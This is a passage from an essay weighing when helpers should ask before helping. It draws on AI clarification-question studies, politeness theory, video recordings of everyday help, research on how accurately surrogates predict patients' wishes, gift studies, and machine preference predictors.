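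Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar program, REVOIR. It has a language model list several things the user might mean, scores each against the conversation, and simulates the results of asking and of acting. In one test, it planned cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen for users with preferences it wasn't told about, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

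REVOIR also beat a program that always asked, by about 6 percentage points, when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. Without those examples, it only about matched that program, though it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The 6-point gap therefore doesn't mean that asking did harm, but most of the extra questions evidently helped very little.

### Wasted and duplicated work

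The helper's effort, e, matters to recipients too, because a volunteer who spends an afternoon helping someone who didn't need it can't spend that afternoon on someone who did. A norm that spares helpers wasted effort therefore does some good for recipients as a group, even when the person being asked gains nothing.

Duplicated work is a special case. Suppose three friends each think of cooking dinner for a new parent, who wants one dinner. Each knows that dinner would be welcome, but each friend's dinner has only a one-in-three chance of being the useful one. With the human figures from the first row of the table, the left side of the inequality is about 16.7, compared with 2 for asking. The cooks bear most of this waste, but the parent has to store the extra food. An AI helper that predicts the parent's wishes perfectly can still be the third to cook, because it doesn't know about the other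 helpers.

A machine's effort also costs some money, because somebody has to pay for the computing. Often that is the user, in which case e falls on the recipient instead of the helper. In the second row of the table, a bill equivalent to more than 5 minutes would make asking the better choice again.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how such waste builds up. They gave AI agents 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a piece of information, then supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. They counted an action as wasted if an agent with full instructions hadn't taken it. On simulated office tasks, none of the agent's earlier actions were wasted when the information came at the 10% point, but 21.7% were when it came at the 90% point. On a set of short tasks using software tools, the share rose from 38.4%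 to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits, since some of the actions counted as wasted were useful exploration.

Late answers also helped less, and the size of the drop depended on what information was missing. On the short tool tasks, agents that never learned the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Learning it 10% of the way through the task raised this to 78%, close to the 80% for agents that knew it from the start. Learning it 30% of the way through raised the chance only to 50%, and learning it at 70% made no difference. Information about which data to use became less useful more slowly, and still helped a little at the halfway point.

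Gulati and colleagues explain this with a bound. If C is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, an answer is worth at most (1 − C) times its value at the start. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so C rises quickly when the goal is the missing information. This supports asking before starting when the question is about what someone wants done, but less so when it is about details.

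Their summary makes the stronger claim that waiting past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. That is true of some results, such as data supplied at 90% on the tool tasks (25%, against 33% with no answer), but not for a set of programming tasks, where agents that learned the goal at 90% still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

When the researchers let three models from late 2025 choose whether and when to ask over 300 sessions, none asked early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

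### Interruption and delay

Both questions and unasked help interrupt the recipient. A colleague who starts rearranging your spreadsheet while you are working in it takes more of your attention than one who asks whether you'd like it rearranged. Asking also lets you accept the help but postpone it to a better time. When help is likely to arrive at a bad moment, the interruption it would cause is a reason to ask. That interruption belongs in L, while the interruption from the question belongs in c_r.

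Models often set c_r at a flat rate per question. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it more finely in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They add 1 unit for each question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the user had already given the answer. To check this scale, they had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators found the conversation with the higher score more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. Question length predicted their judgements hardly better than chance, so pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do.

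Zhang and colleagues then limited eight language models to one, two or three questions per task in four kinds of customer service. The limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, and the models kept 86–94% of the score they achieved with unlimited questions. But the models could earn most of that score without asking anything, and the limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of what asking added. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention, and on the model. In a telecoms test with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

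Remembering earlier answers lowers c_r further. When each model checked its proposed questions against a record of what the user had already said, the attention cost fell by about another 13%, with little loss of score. One answer can also cover many occasions. In the last row of the table, the machine should act because a question saves only 0.3 and costs 1. But if the same answer would settle the next ten occasions, the question saves 3, so the machine should ask. An assistant can be right to ask once whether to reorder the coffee every month, even though asking every month would be a nuisance. REVOIR would miss this benefit because it calculates only one step ahead.

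Asking first can also save time by keeping a helper from doing the wrong job, such as building a whole report on calendar quarters for someone who meant fiscal quarters. But it delays help that the person wants, and if someone is choking, that delay does far more harm than asking could prevent.

Waiting gets worse when one person has several helpers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a manager with several AI agents, each missing one fact. In every period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do other work, or ask the manager, who is only sometimes free and answers one question at a time. The model has separate penalties for delay, searching, notifying the manager, and the time the manager spends answering.

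An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, giving an agent one extra unit of work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the manager ends up answering. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge whether an agent wastes people's time.

While the manager answers one agent, the others in the queue also have to wait. If two agents both need the manager's answer to continue, and the manager is free half the time, the one that goes second waits two extra periods on average. If that wait takes 2 minutes of the recipient's time in the worked example, c_r rises from 1 to 3, which cancels the advantage of asking in the third row.

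Wang and colleagues show that scoring each task on its own cannot always put the questions in the best order. In one example, the manager should answer a question about urgent task A before one about task B. Adding a third task that only the manager can settle reverses this order, because the records will probably answer A's question, which would leave the manager free for the third task.

One proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of two simple rules that always ask and a third that searches once before asking. Its cost was only 1.1% lower than that of an otherwise identical policy that treats each agent separately, though the difference rose to 12.1% with 48 tasks.

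They also ran a small case study of language models carrying out purchasing tasks. The models made no errors, and the policy had the lowest average cost, or tied for it, in all four settings. Its advantage over treating agents separately was clearest when the person was rarely free and searching had a high cost, where it reached 11.2%. However, results varied a lot between the ten sets of tasks in each setting.

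These agents never act on a guess, so the model includes no loss from wrong help. It can be used to work out how to divide a person's attention, but not when an agent should stop asking and guess.

### When mistakes are easy to undo

L is what the recipient finally loses, which can be much less than the immediate damage. Suppose a mistake would leave her 30 worse off if it stood, but only 2 worse off if she reversed it. If she always notices the mistake, her expected loss when the machine in the third row acts without asking is only 0.2, so the machine no longer needs to ask.

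The recipient can undo a mistake only if she notices it. If s is the chance that she does, the expected loss from a wrong guess is 2s + 30(1 − s). With s at 0.8 the machine should still act, but at 0.7 the expected loss from acting is 1.04, just more than the loss from asking. An "undo" button therefore justifies acting first only if people catch most of the mistakes. Relying on it also means the recipient has to check the result, which she wouldn't have to do if the machine had asked. A human helper also loses his 20 minutes even if the result is undone.

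Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether programs take corrections into account, using 2,000 ambiguous questions. In one version, the program's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. With a small language model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while all the other methods needed more.

In the main version of that test, the simulated user corrected any answer that missed the intended meaning. Real people often can't tell when an answer addresses a slightly different question from the one they asked, so the test probably makes acting first look safer than it is.

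Designers can lower L in advance. Horvitz recommended making a service easy to dismiss and limiting the harm from poor guesses. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored one of its questions, the question disappeared.

A machine can often split a job in the same way, by doing the reversible part unasked and stopping before the rest. For example, it can draft a reply to an angry customer and ask before sending it. A human who did this would risk wasting the effort of writing, but a machine drafts with almost no effort. It can therefore ask later than a human would, and the person being helped still decides whether to send the reply.

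### What the models leave out

None of the five AI studies includes v. In REVOIR, the burdens on the user are reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per question, and Wang and colleagues apply penalties for notifying and answering. Gulati and colleagues record only whether the task succeeded and how much work was wasted. In all of these studies, a question can help only by providing information.

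The attention measure used by Zhang and colleagues goes further by penalizing questions whose main merit might be v. A question scores well only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Asking someone to confirm the return of their only order fails this test, even if that person likes to make the final decision. The annotators did find conversations with low-scoring questions more tiring, which is some evidence that such confirmations are unwelcome in customer service. But they read transcripts of simulated conversations and weren't asked whether the user had kept control. The study also exempts confirmations that the company's own rules require, so the measure leaves out some of the most familiar ask-first customs.

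The models also start after the user has requested something. They deal with what the person wants done and hardly at all with whether the person wants help, which the stranger at the kerb needs to know. LookOut is closer to that case because it had to infer whether to step in.

REVOIR treats the user's intention as already fixed but hidden, so a question can only uncover it. But being asked may lead someone who hasn't decided to make up their mind. If making choices also maintains the ability to choose, as Mill thought, part of v arrives years later, and a program that looks only one step ahead would miss it.

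Adding v to these programs would be easy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the cost of a question, and a question that does someone good could have a negative cost. Estimating v is harder. It can be negative, as it was for Ernest, who would have hated to be asked about his debts. Dong and colleagues similarly warn that clarifying questions may call for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, although their formula doesn't account for this. The value of v probably also varies with the decision and the number of earlier questions, and it may differ when a machine is asking.

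Setting v to zero in a simulation doesn't show that it is zero. Evidence about v has to come from recipients, through experiments on unasked help and studies of control in care homes, and from people's reactions when software takes the initiative. Tests of how well helpers predict what others want can supply realistic values of p, but the better the prediction, the more the decision to ask depends on v. As p approaches 1, the inequality shrinks to v > c_h + c_r, so asking is better only if being asked is worth more than the trouble it causes. In the last row of the table, the machine is 99% sure and should act without asking if v is zero. Asking becomes the better choice once being asked is worth slightly more than 0.7 of a minute to the recipient.

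## Recordings of everyday help and the politeness account

The ask-or-act inequality is mostly about what a helper might get wrong. Linguists have a different account of when people ask. In their account, a helper can have a reason to ask even if he is certain the other person wants help. In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) compared how speakers of English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal put things politely, and argued that the same principles underlie politeness everywhere.

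Brown and Levinson split Goffman's idea of face into two kinds. Positive face is the wish that others approve of what one wants, which an insult threatens. Negative face is the wish to act without others getting in the way, which an order threatens.

An offer of help also threatens negative face, however kindly the helper means it. The woman at the kerb has to accept or refuse, and if she accepts, she may owe the stranger something. Thanking him humbles her slightly because it acknowledges the debt. Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, notes that Brown and Levinson's scheme leaves out refused offers, but that by its logic a refusal threatens the positive face of the person who offered. Refusing can suggest that the offer wasn't worth having, or that he was presuming too much.

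### Adding up the threat

Brown and Levinson give the weight of a face-threatening act as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. When W is small, people just go ahead. As W grows, they first add friendliness, then apologies and questions that let the other person decline, then only hint, and finally say nothing. For a helper, this means moving from providing help to offering it, and finally to waiting for a request.

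The formula has no natural units. Suppose we rate each term from 1 to 7, and that none of the recipients has much power over the helper:

| Act | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing your husband a knife while you cook together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Holding a door for a stranger | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cutting up your husband's dinner for him | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Taking a stranger's arm at a kerb | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

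The formula gives the right results for the first and last rows. People pass knives without a word, and the advice for sighted strangers is to ask before touching anyone. The middle rows are less convincing, since most husbands would mind the dinner much more than most strangers would mind the door. We could raise R for the dinner, but a formula that we adjust to fit the answer doesn't explain much. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, argued that researchers should pay more attention to what they mean by those two terms.

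The formula has no term for whether the help is right. If the stranger knew that the woman wanted to cross, W would still be 14. The formula also implies that helpers will take less care with people who have little power over them, so a nurse should be more likely to ask before straightening a senior doctor's collar than a patient's. If people do behave like this, the norm gives the least protection to the people who risk the most by objecting.

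### Offers that honour people

Critics of the theory mainly object that it treats a Western ideal of the independent individual as universal. Koutlaki recorded about 60 Persian speakers at dinners, on family visits and in the Tehran bazaar, and interviewed others about politeness. She argues that among Persian speakers an offer enhances the face of both people, because it shows that the speaker knows and respects the rules they share.

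Koutlaki also cites similar objections from elsewhere. Gu argued that Chinese speakers don't ordinarily feel that an offer or an invitation restricts their freedom. Nwoye reported that the Igbo exchange food, tools and help every day, and that nobody feels imposed on when asked for them.

Most of Koutlaki's speakers were friends, relatives or acquaintances, so Brown and Levinson could reply that the social distance (D) between them was small. But a small D can only make the threat small. It can't turn an offer into an honour, because every term in the sum adds to the threat. If Koutlaki is right, concern for face sometimes gives people a reason to offer more, even if some of those offers are rituals. It doesn't give them a reason to help without asking, since an offer lets the other person accept or refuse.

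Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a shift in research from mainly linguistic approaches to studying how people negotiate politeness as they interact. To study small acts of help this way, researchers watch video of them.

### From visible trouble to a request

In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) used about 300 cases from recordings of British and American friends, relatives and colleagues. Their term "recruitment" covers every way one person comes to help another with an immediate practical problem, whether or not anybody asks.

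People often try to solve a problem themselves first. In a recording of a barbecue, Alison stops, frowns, puts her hand to her chin and looks around for a lighter. Her friends are all facing the other way, and after about two seconds she finds it. If somebody had been watching, her search would have given them a chance to help. In another recording, Mark tilts his head to see a picture that is upside down from his side of the table, and Rachael lifts the book so he can see it properly.

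Sometimes a sound has the same effect. Travis, who is trying to sign a form on his knee, says "oh god". Kevin turns and looks at the form for about 0.6 seconds, then holds out a stack of papers to lean on and asks whether Travis wants it. He says, "no. I'll cope."

When nobody picks up on the trouble, the person who has it can ask. For example, Liz rubs her lip while looking at Charlotte, who turns away. A few seconds later, Liz asks to borrow some more of Charlotte's moisturizer. People can also skip the earlier steps, as Graham does when he has rolled a cigarette and asks a friend to pass the matches.

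Kendrick and Drew say that a request obliges the other person to respond, while a complaint, a groan or a visible struggle only creates an opportunity to help. At the far end of their scale, people help before any struggle begins. For example, when Becky's phone rings in the next room, Shannon starts to slide her chair out of the way before Becky reaches it.

People try alone, let the trouble show and then ask, and this order fits both accounts of the norms. Someone who fixes her own problem incurs no debt, and someone who lets it show can get help without imposing on anyone. But Liz also knows best whether her lip is sore, and by asking, she tells Charlotte exactly what would help, which she hadn't done by rubbing it. Kevin's short wait is just as ambiguous. He may have been leaving Travis room to manage, or he may have needed the time to see what was wrong, since "oh god" didn't identify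 the problem.

### Eleven hundred small needs

Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, counted such events in eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Siwu (Ghana), Cha'palaa (Ecuador) and Murrinhpatha (northern Australia). They used about 41 hours of video showing 363 people in 112 informal gatherings of family, friends and neighbours. An event began when one adult signalled a need for immediate help, for example by saying "I need a knife" or visibly straining to reach a light switch.

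The recordings contained 1,100 events, or one every 2.3 minutes on average. The rate ranged from one every 74 seconds among Siwu speakers to one every 4.4 minutes among Cha'palaa speakers. What people were doing explained these differences better than their language did. During tasks such as cooking, someone signalled a need every 1.7 minutes on average, compared with every 7.7 minutes when people were just talking.

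The other person usually helped, complying on average seven times as often as refusing and six times as often as ignoring the signal. (The totals were 752 compliances, 90 refusals and 108 ignored signals, which give slightly higher ratios, presumably because the averages weight the languages equally.) Relatives were no more likely to help than friends and neighbours. Murrinhpatha speakers had about three times the average odds of ignoring a signal. One of the researchers, Joe Blythe, has speculated that ignoring people developed there as a way to deal with persistent demands for goods and services.

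When the researchers tested these categories on some of the English cases, they at first agreed only 66% of the time about how the person had responded, so they narrowed the instructions and coded the responses again.

In most of the languages, most people who helped did so without speaking. English and Italian speakers more often said something like "Sure" first, which Rossi and colleagues connect with the way people ask in those languages. "Can you bring me a knife?" calls for an answer, while "Bring me a knife", the more common form across the sample, calls only for the action. The question respects the helper's freedom to say no, and "Sure" expresses the helper's agreement, so this pattern isn't evidence that people in England or Italy take more care to get the recipient's agreement.

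Refusals were nearly always spoken, and 67 of the 90 included a reason, such as "I'm busy". Only six were a bare "no". Chen, in *Chinese Politeness*, follows Brown and Levinson in arguing that people elaborate when they refuse but not when they accept because only refusing threatens someone's face. That is plausible, but reasons also help the person asking, who knows to look elsewhere after hearing "There's too little left" and to try again later after hearing "I'm busy".

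### Why both accounts fit

People who know each other well often help with small things without checking aloud first. Politeness theory predicts this because social distance (D) and the degree of imposition (R) are both near their minimum.

The knowledge account predicts it too. Suppose your sister is reaching for a light switch beside you. You are 95% sure that she wants the light on, and a mistake would waste two seconds of her time and two of yours. Leaving out any value she puts on being asked, the left side of the ask-or-act inequality is 0.05 × (2 + 2), or 0.2 seconds. Asking would take each of you one second, or 2 seconds in total, so you should press the switch without asking. At the kerb, the stranger might be only 50% sure. If a mistake would waste two minutes of the woman's time and one of his, the left side is 90 seconds, and he should ask.

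We would expect the same pattern if the norms protect competence and control, since having a light switched on for you takes away very little control. We would also expect it if the norms mainly save helpers effort, since switching on a light takes hardly any.

The two accounts agree about the family kitchen because closeness, shared knowledge and low stakes occur together there. To tell the accounts apart, we would need recordings of situations where these conditions don't all occur together. For example, an airport assistant who has read a passenger's instructions is a stranger to her but knows what she wants. He has reason to ask before taking her arm out of concern for face, but much less reason to ask for information. A brother helping his sister after an operation is close to her but may not know which movements hurt, so his stronger reason to ask is to find out. Recordings of nurses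 with patients and with senior colleagues would allow another comparison, because P changes while the danger of a wrong guess could stay the same.

Rossi and colleagues deliberately left out formal and institutional encounters, and they say future research should cover those and strangers. They come closest to varying social distance (D) when they compare relatives with other familiar people, which is a narrow range. That comparison also covers only how often people signalled needs and got help, not how carefully anyone offered it.

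Telephone calls provide some of the missing variety. Kendrick and Drew (2014), in *The putative preference for offers over requests*, examined 58 offers and 39 requests to test whether people would generally rather receive an offer than have to ask. They found no such general preference, and some offers were as awkward as any request. When Emma mentions that she doesn't know how to get Barbara to the bus depot, Lottie immediately says she'll take her. But when Leslie rings Mary, whose husband has lost his job, she first says she hopes Mary doesn't mind her getting in touch, explains how she met him, and describes a friend who went through the same thing. She then offers the address of a firm that might help.

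Politeness theory predicts Leslie's caution, because the subject is painful and the offer implies that the family needs help. But she also mentions that the husband had hoped for another job and that she doesn't know how that went. If he had got it, Mary could have said so before Leslie made an offer he didn't need. The same sentences protect Mary's face and check whether the help is needed, so even a detailed transcript can't show which purpose matters more.

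### The help the camera doesn't count

The sample also contains only signalled needs, which seriously limits what it can show about unasked help. If someone has already said "Pass me the knife", the helper has no reason to ask whether she wants it, so his not asking doesn't show that he would help without her agreement. Cases where someone strains towards the switch and says nothing would be a better test. Rossi and colleagues include such cases but don't report them separately, and they don't count how often helpers offered before acting. They say that only five events ended with a question such as "Which knife?", but that count leaves out events where the helper asked and then helped, because those ended in help.

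The count leaves out people who hid a need, people who met their own need as Alison did, and people who received help without giving any sign of wanting it. The high rate of compliance therefore measures how willing people are to help when they see a need, not how often unasked help is welcome.

Thanking someone for help doesn't show whether the help was wanted. In one of the 2016 recordings, Dustin swirls the ice in his nearly empty glass, and Tyler gets up, takes the glass and goes to make him another drink. Kendrick and Drew think Dustin was only settling the remaining liquid before a last sip, because he had begun to raise the glass to his mouth. Dustin says "thank you", as he would whether or not he wanted another drink.

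## Tests of how well helpers predict what others want

If Kendrick and Drew are right about Dustin's glass, Tyler misread a friend who was sitting with him. Asking is worth the trouble as a way to get information only if helpers make such mistakes fairly often. The recordings can't show how often they do, because nobody asked Dustin what he had wanted. Other researchers have measured this by asking one person what they want, asking someone else to guess, and comparing their answers.

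### Relatives and medical treatment

Most of these tests involve surrogates, the people who decide for a patient who can no longer decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many parts of the world, surrogates must follow a standard called substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made rather than the one the surrogates themselves prefer or think is best.

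Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict what treatment patients would want. The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, producing 19,526 pairs of answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma from which they will probably never wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. The patients said what they would want, and the surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

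A coin would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but it makes a poor comparison, because on some of these questions most people want the same thing. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same researchers compared surrogates with a simple rule based on American surveys. The rule says that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of leaving them able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.)

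On average, people who had known the patient for years predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than a rule that used no information about the patient. Their mistakes can differ, though, because the rule is wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, such as someone who would want doctors to keep them alive in a permanent coma, while a relative might know about those wishes. In several studies, doctors were even less accurate than surrogates, although doctors know the treatments best.

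A helper who is wrong one time in three should usually ask. If asking takes a minute in total, the ask-or-act inequality favours it whenever a mistake would waste more than about three minutes. But the 68% accuracy figure is for surrogates predicting treatment preferences, so it doesn't estimate how often helpers are right about ordinary wants. A woman may know how her husband takes his tea but not what he thinks about ventilators, and he may not have thought about them either. The scenarios were also hypothetical and put no pressure on the surrogates, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies.

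Some of the mistakes probably come from people assuming that others share their preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partners to make decisions similar to their own.

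Relatives can also know what someone cares about without knowing how much. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 papers, in which surrogates' median accuracy was 71%. In one study they cover, of 228 pairs of people with dementia and their carers, the carers tended to underestimate how much the person with dementia cared about who helped with their care and about not being a burden. If that is typical, helpers are likely to underrate people's reasons for wanting a say in how they are helped, as well as in what is done.

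### Whether talking beforehand helps

If surrogates mispredict patients' wishes because they lack information, they should do better after talking to the patient about treatment. The 2006 review found that they didn't, and that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the default next of kin. This is a problem for the view that the point of asking is to find out what people want.

Later evidence is more encouraging, but mixed. Clayton and colleagues count five papers in which planning or discussion was linked to better predictions. In one small study, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were 29% more accurate on average. But in data on 2,750 pairs, discussion was linked to less uncertainty but not to fewer mistakes. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, similarly concludes from earlier research that people who have talked are mainly less likely to answer "I don't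 know".

Couples who discuss death may differ from other couples in many ways, so randomised trials are more informative. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* reports a trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Pairs who planned ahead with dialysis centre staff agreed more about the goals of end-of-life care than pairs who received usual care. In a Swiss hospital trial with 115 severely ill patients, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases after planning with a trained facilitator, and in 30% without it. In a third trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement held steady or improved on all 12 questions after the discussion, but the changes weren't statistically significant.

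Staff led the conversations in all three trials, which may be why these worked better than ordinary talk between relatives. Surrogates and patients may also picture different things. A father's remark that he "wouldn't want to live like that" is little help to his daughter if they have different ideas of "that". Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 14 pairs in which every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard the condition described. The study is too small for these figures to mean much, but the explanation is plausible.

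The Swiss trial also shows that knowing someone's wishes doesn't ensure they are followed. Twice as many surrogates or doctors knew what the patient wanted, but patients' wishes were no more likely to be fulfilled, except that more patients died where they had hoped to (29%, against 11%).

Answers also go out of date. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. A helper who asked last year therefore has weaker evidence than one who asks now.

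### Gifts

Gifts are a useful comparison because the stakes are low and the giver often knows the recipient well. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students to estimate what their holiday gifts had cost and what the gifts were worth to them. He estimated that between a tenth and a third of the gifts' value was lost because recipients wouldn't have paid full price for them. Gifts from friends and partners lost less than gifts from more distant relatives, as we would expect if the loss comes from givers not knowing what recipients like.

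Waldfogel told the students to ignore sentimental value, which is much of the reason people give presents instead of cash. His figures therefore measure how well givers guess what people want to own, but they don't show that recipients would have been happier without the gifts.

Across five studies in *Give them what they want* (2011), Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn found that recipients appreciated gifts they had asked for more than gifts they hadn't. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally. Givers also thought a gift they chose themselves would seem more thoughtful, but recipients didn't find it more thoughtful.

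These givers chose worse presents than the recipients would have chosen, and they overestimated the credit they would get for choosing. Overestimating this credit gives helpers a bad reason not to ask. Someone who believes that asking spoils the gesture will keep guessing even when a list is available. We can't tell from these studies whether recipients also valued being listened to, because a requested gift is usually a better gift as well.

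### Helpers who expect too little thanks

Helpers also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how pleased people will be. In *Social prediction errors in assisting strangers*, Li and Liu (2025) gave 240 Chinese students three scenes in which one stranger asks another for help with lifting a suitcase onto a luggage rack, taking a photo, or finding a bookshop. Half imagined being the helper and predicted how the other person would feel, and the other half imagined being the person who asked. In some students' versions, the help succeeded. In the rest, the helper knocked over a cup of water, dropped and broke the phone, or led the way in the wrong direction.

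The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −7 (complaining) to 7 (grateful).

| Scene | Success: helpers' prediction | Success: recipients' rating | Failure: helpers' prediction | Failure: recipients' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 4.65 | 6.38 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| Photo | 4.83 | 6.33 | −1.43 | −0.85 |
| Bookshop | 5.22 | 5.82 | −0.20 | −1.15 |

Helpers clearly underestimated gratitude for help with the suitcase, and for help with the photo when it succeeded. The difference for the broken phone could easily be chance, and the bookshop showed no reliable difference overall. The paper's text and its table of averages give opposite results for how warm the bookshop helper seemed, so that result is best left aside. An earlier study of friends, which Li and Liu adapted, found the largest underestimates when help failed. Among strangers, helpers underestimated gratitude more for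 the photo when help succeeded, while the gap for the suitcase was about as large whether help succeeded or failed.

Nobody in this experiment gave or received help, so it compares one group's guesses with another's. More importantly, the person in each scene had asked for help. The helper with the suitcase already knew that the woman wanted it on the rack, and misjudged only how grateful she would be. The finding is a reason to say yes more readily to people who ask, but it doesn't bear on whether to help people who haven't.

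*Too Reluctant to Reach Out* (2022), by James Dungan, David Munguia Gomez and Nicholas Epley, provides better evidence on that point because it covers support that people expressed without being asked. In one experiment, 120 students sent messages of support to people they knew. In another, 50 pairs of adults who had just met talked in person, and one person in each pair expressed support for the other. In both experiments, the people giving support underestimated how positively the recipients would respond. A further study with 300 adults suggested that this happens because people giving support worry about whether they are doing it competently, while people receiving it pay more attention to its warmth.

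This counts against waiting for a request, but not against asking first. Someone who stays quiet for fear of intruding is probably too pessimistic, and may also be relying on the other person to speak up, which embarrassment often prevents. But a kind message leaves the recipient free to ignore it, so it is much closer to asking "Would you like a hand?" than to taking someone's elbow. The experiments didn't compare help that waited for a yes with help that didn't.

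The gift studies and the support studies are compatible because they measure different things. People tend to underestimate how welcome their concern will be and to overestimate how well they have guessed what would be useful. If both findings hold more widely, helpers should offer help more often and let the other person say what help they want.

### Machine predictions

A statistical model can learn from far more examples than a relative can, and it has no treatment preferences of its own to project onto others. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained models on a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added details about the person's own preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better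 than that person's partner did, and the highest accuracy among the models was 70.6%.

Language models have reached similar figures. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, now an old model, 28 examples of a cancer patient's choices between two treatments that differed in things like expected survival and price. GPT-4 then predicted 20 further choices and got 70.5% right, or 69.9% when the researchers picked the examples at random. With only 5 examples, it was right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

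In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team had GPT-4 predict which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Its reported confidence averaged between 75 and 79 out of 100, close to its accuracy. That is encouraging for a helper that has to decide when to ask, but the helper also has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong, and the averages don't show whether GPT-4 was.

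Both GPT-4 studies used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from statistical patterns in real patients' answers. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can pick up such patterns from a few examples, but real patients may be harder to predict.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had a less favourable result when it tested whether language models could predict people's moral judgements about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing a model 20 of someone's earlier judgements did little or nothing to improve its predictions of the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 judgements was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples evidently contained useful information that the language models didn't use.

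In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 real people trained an AI proxy to speak for them in planning their future care. They agreed with it 86.7% of the time, the highest figure in this section, but the group was very small.

Both sides in the dispute over these tools also cite an experiment in which language models used interviews with people to answer survey questions on their behalf. Both describe the models as about 85% accurate. The original paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, reports that on one large survey the models matched people's answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. People didn't match all their own answers, so the models got fewer than 85% right. The comparison is still fair, because no predictor can be expected to agree with someone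 more often than they agree with themselves.

### The dispute over patient preference predictors

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the patient preference predictor back to the simple rule from 2007, though Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the predictor in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about treatment and use the results to predict what a patient would choose, based on traits such as age, sex and religion. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient, because it would rest on what other people want.

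Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet that objection. They propose training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if a survey showed that most women like S would want it to stop, a model trained on S's own writing might predict that she would want it to continue.

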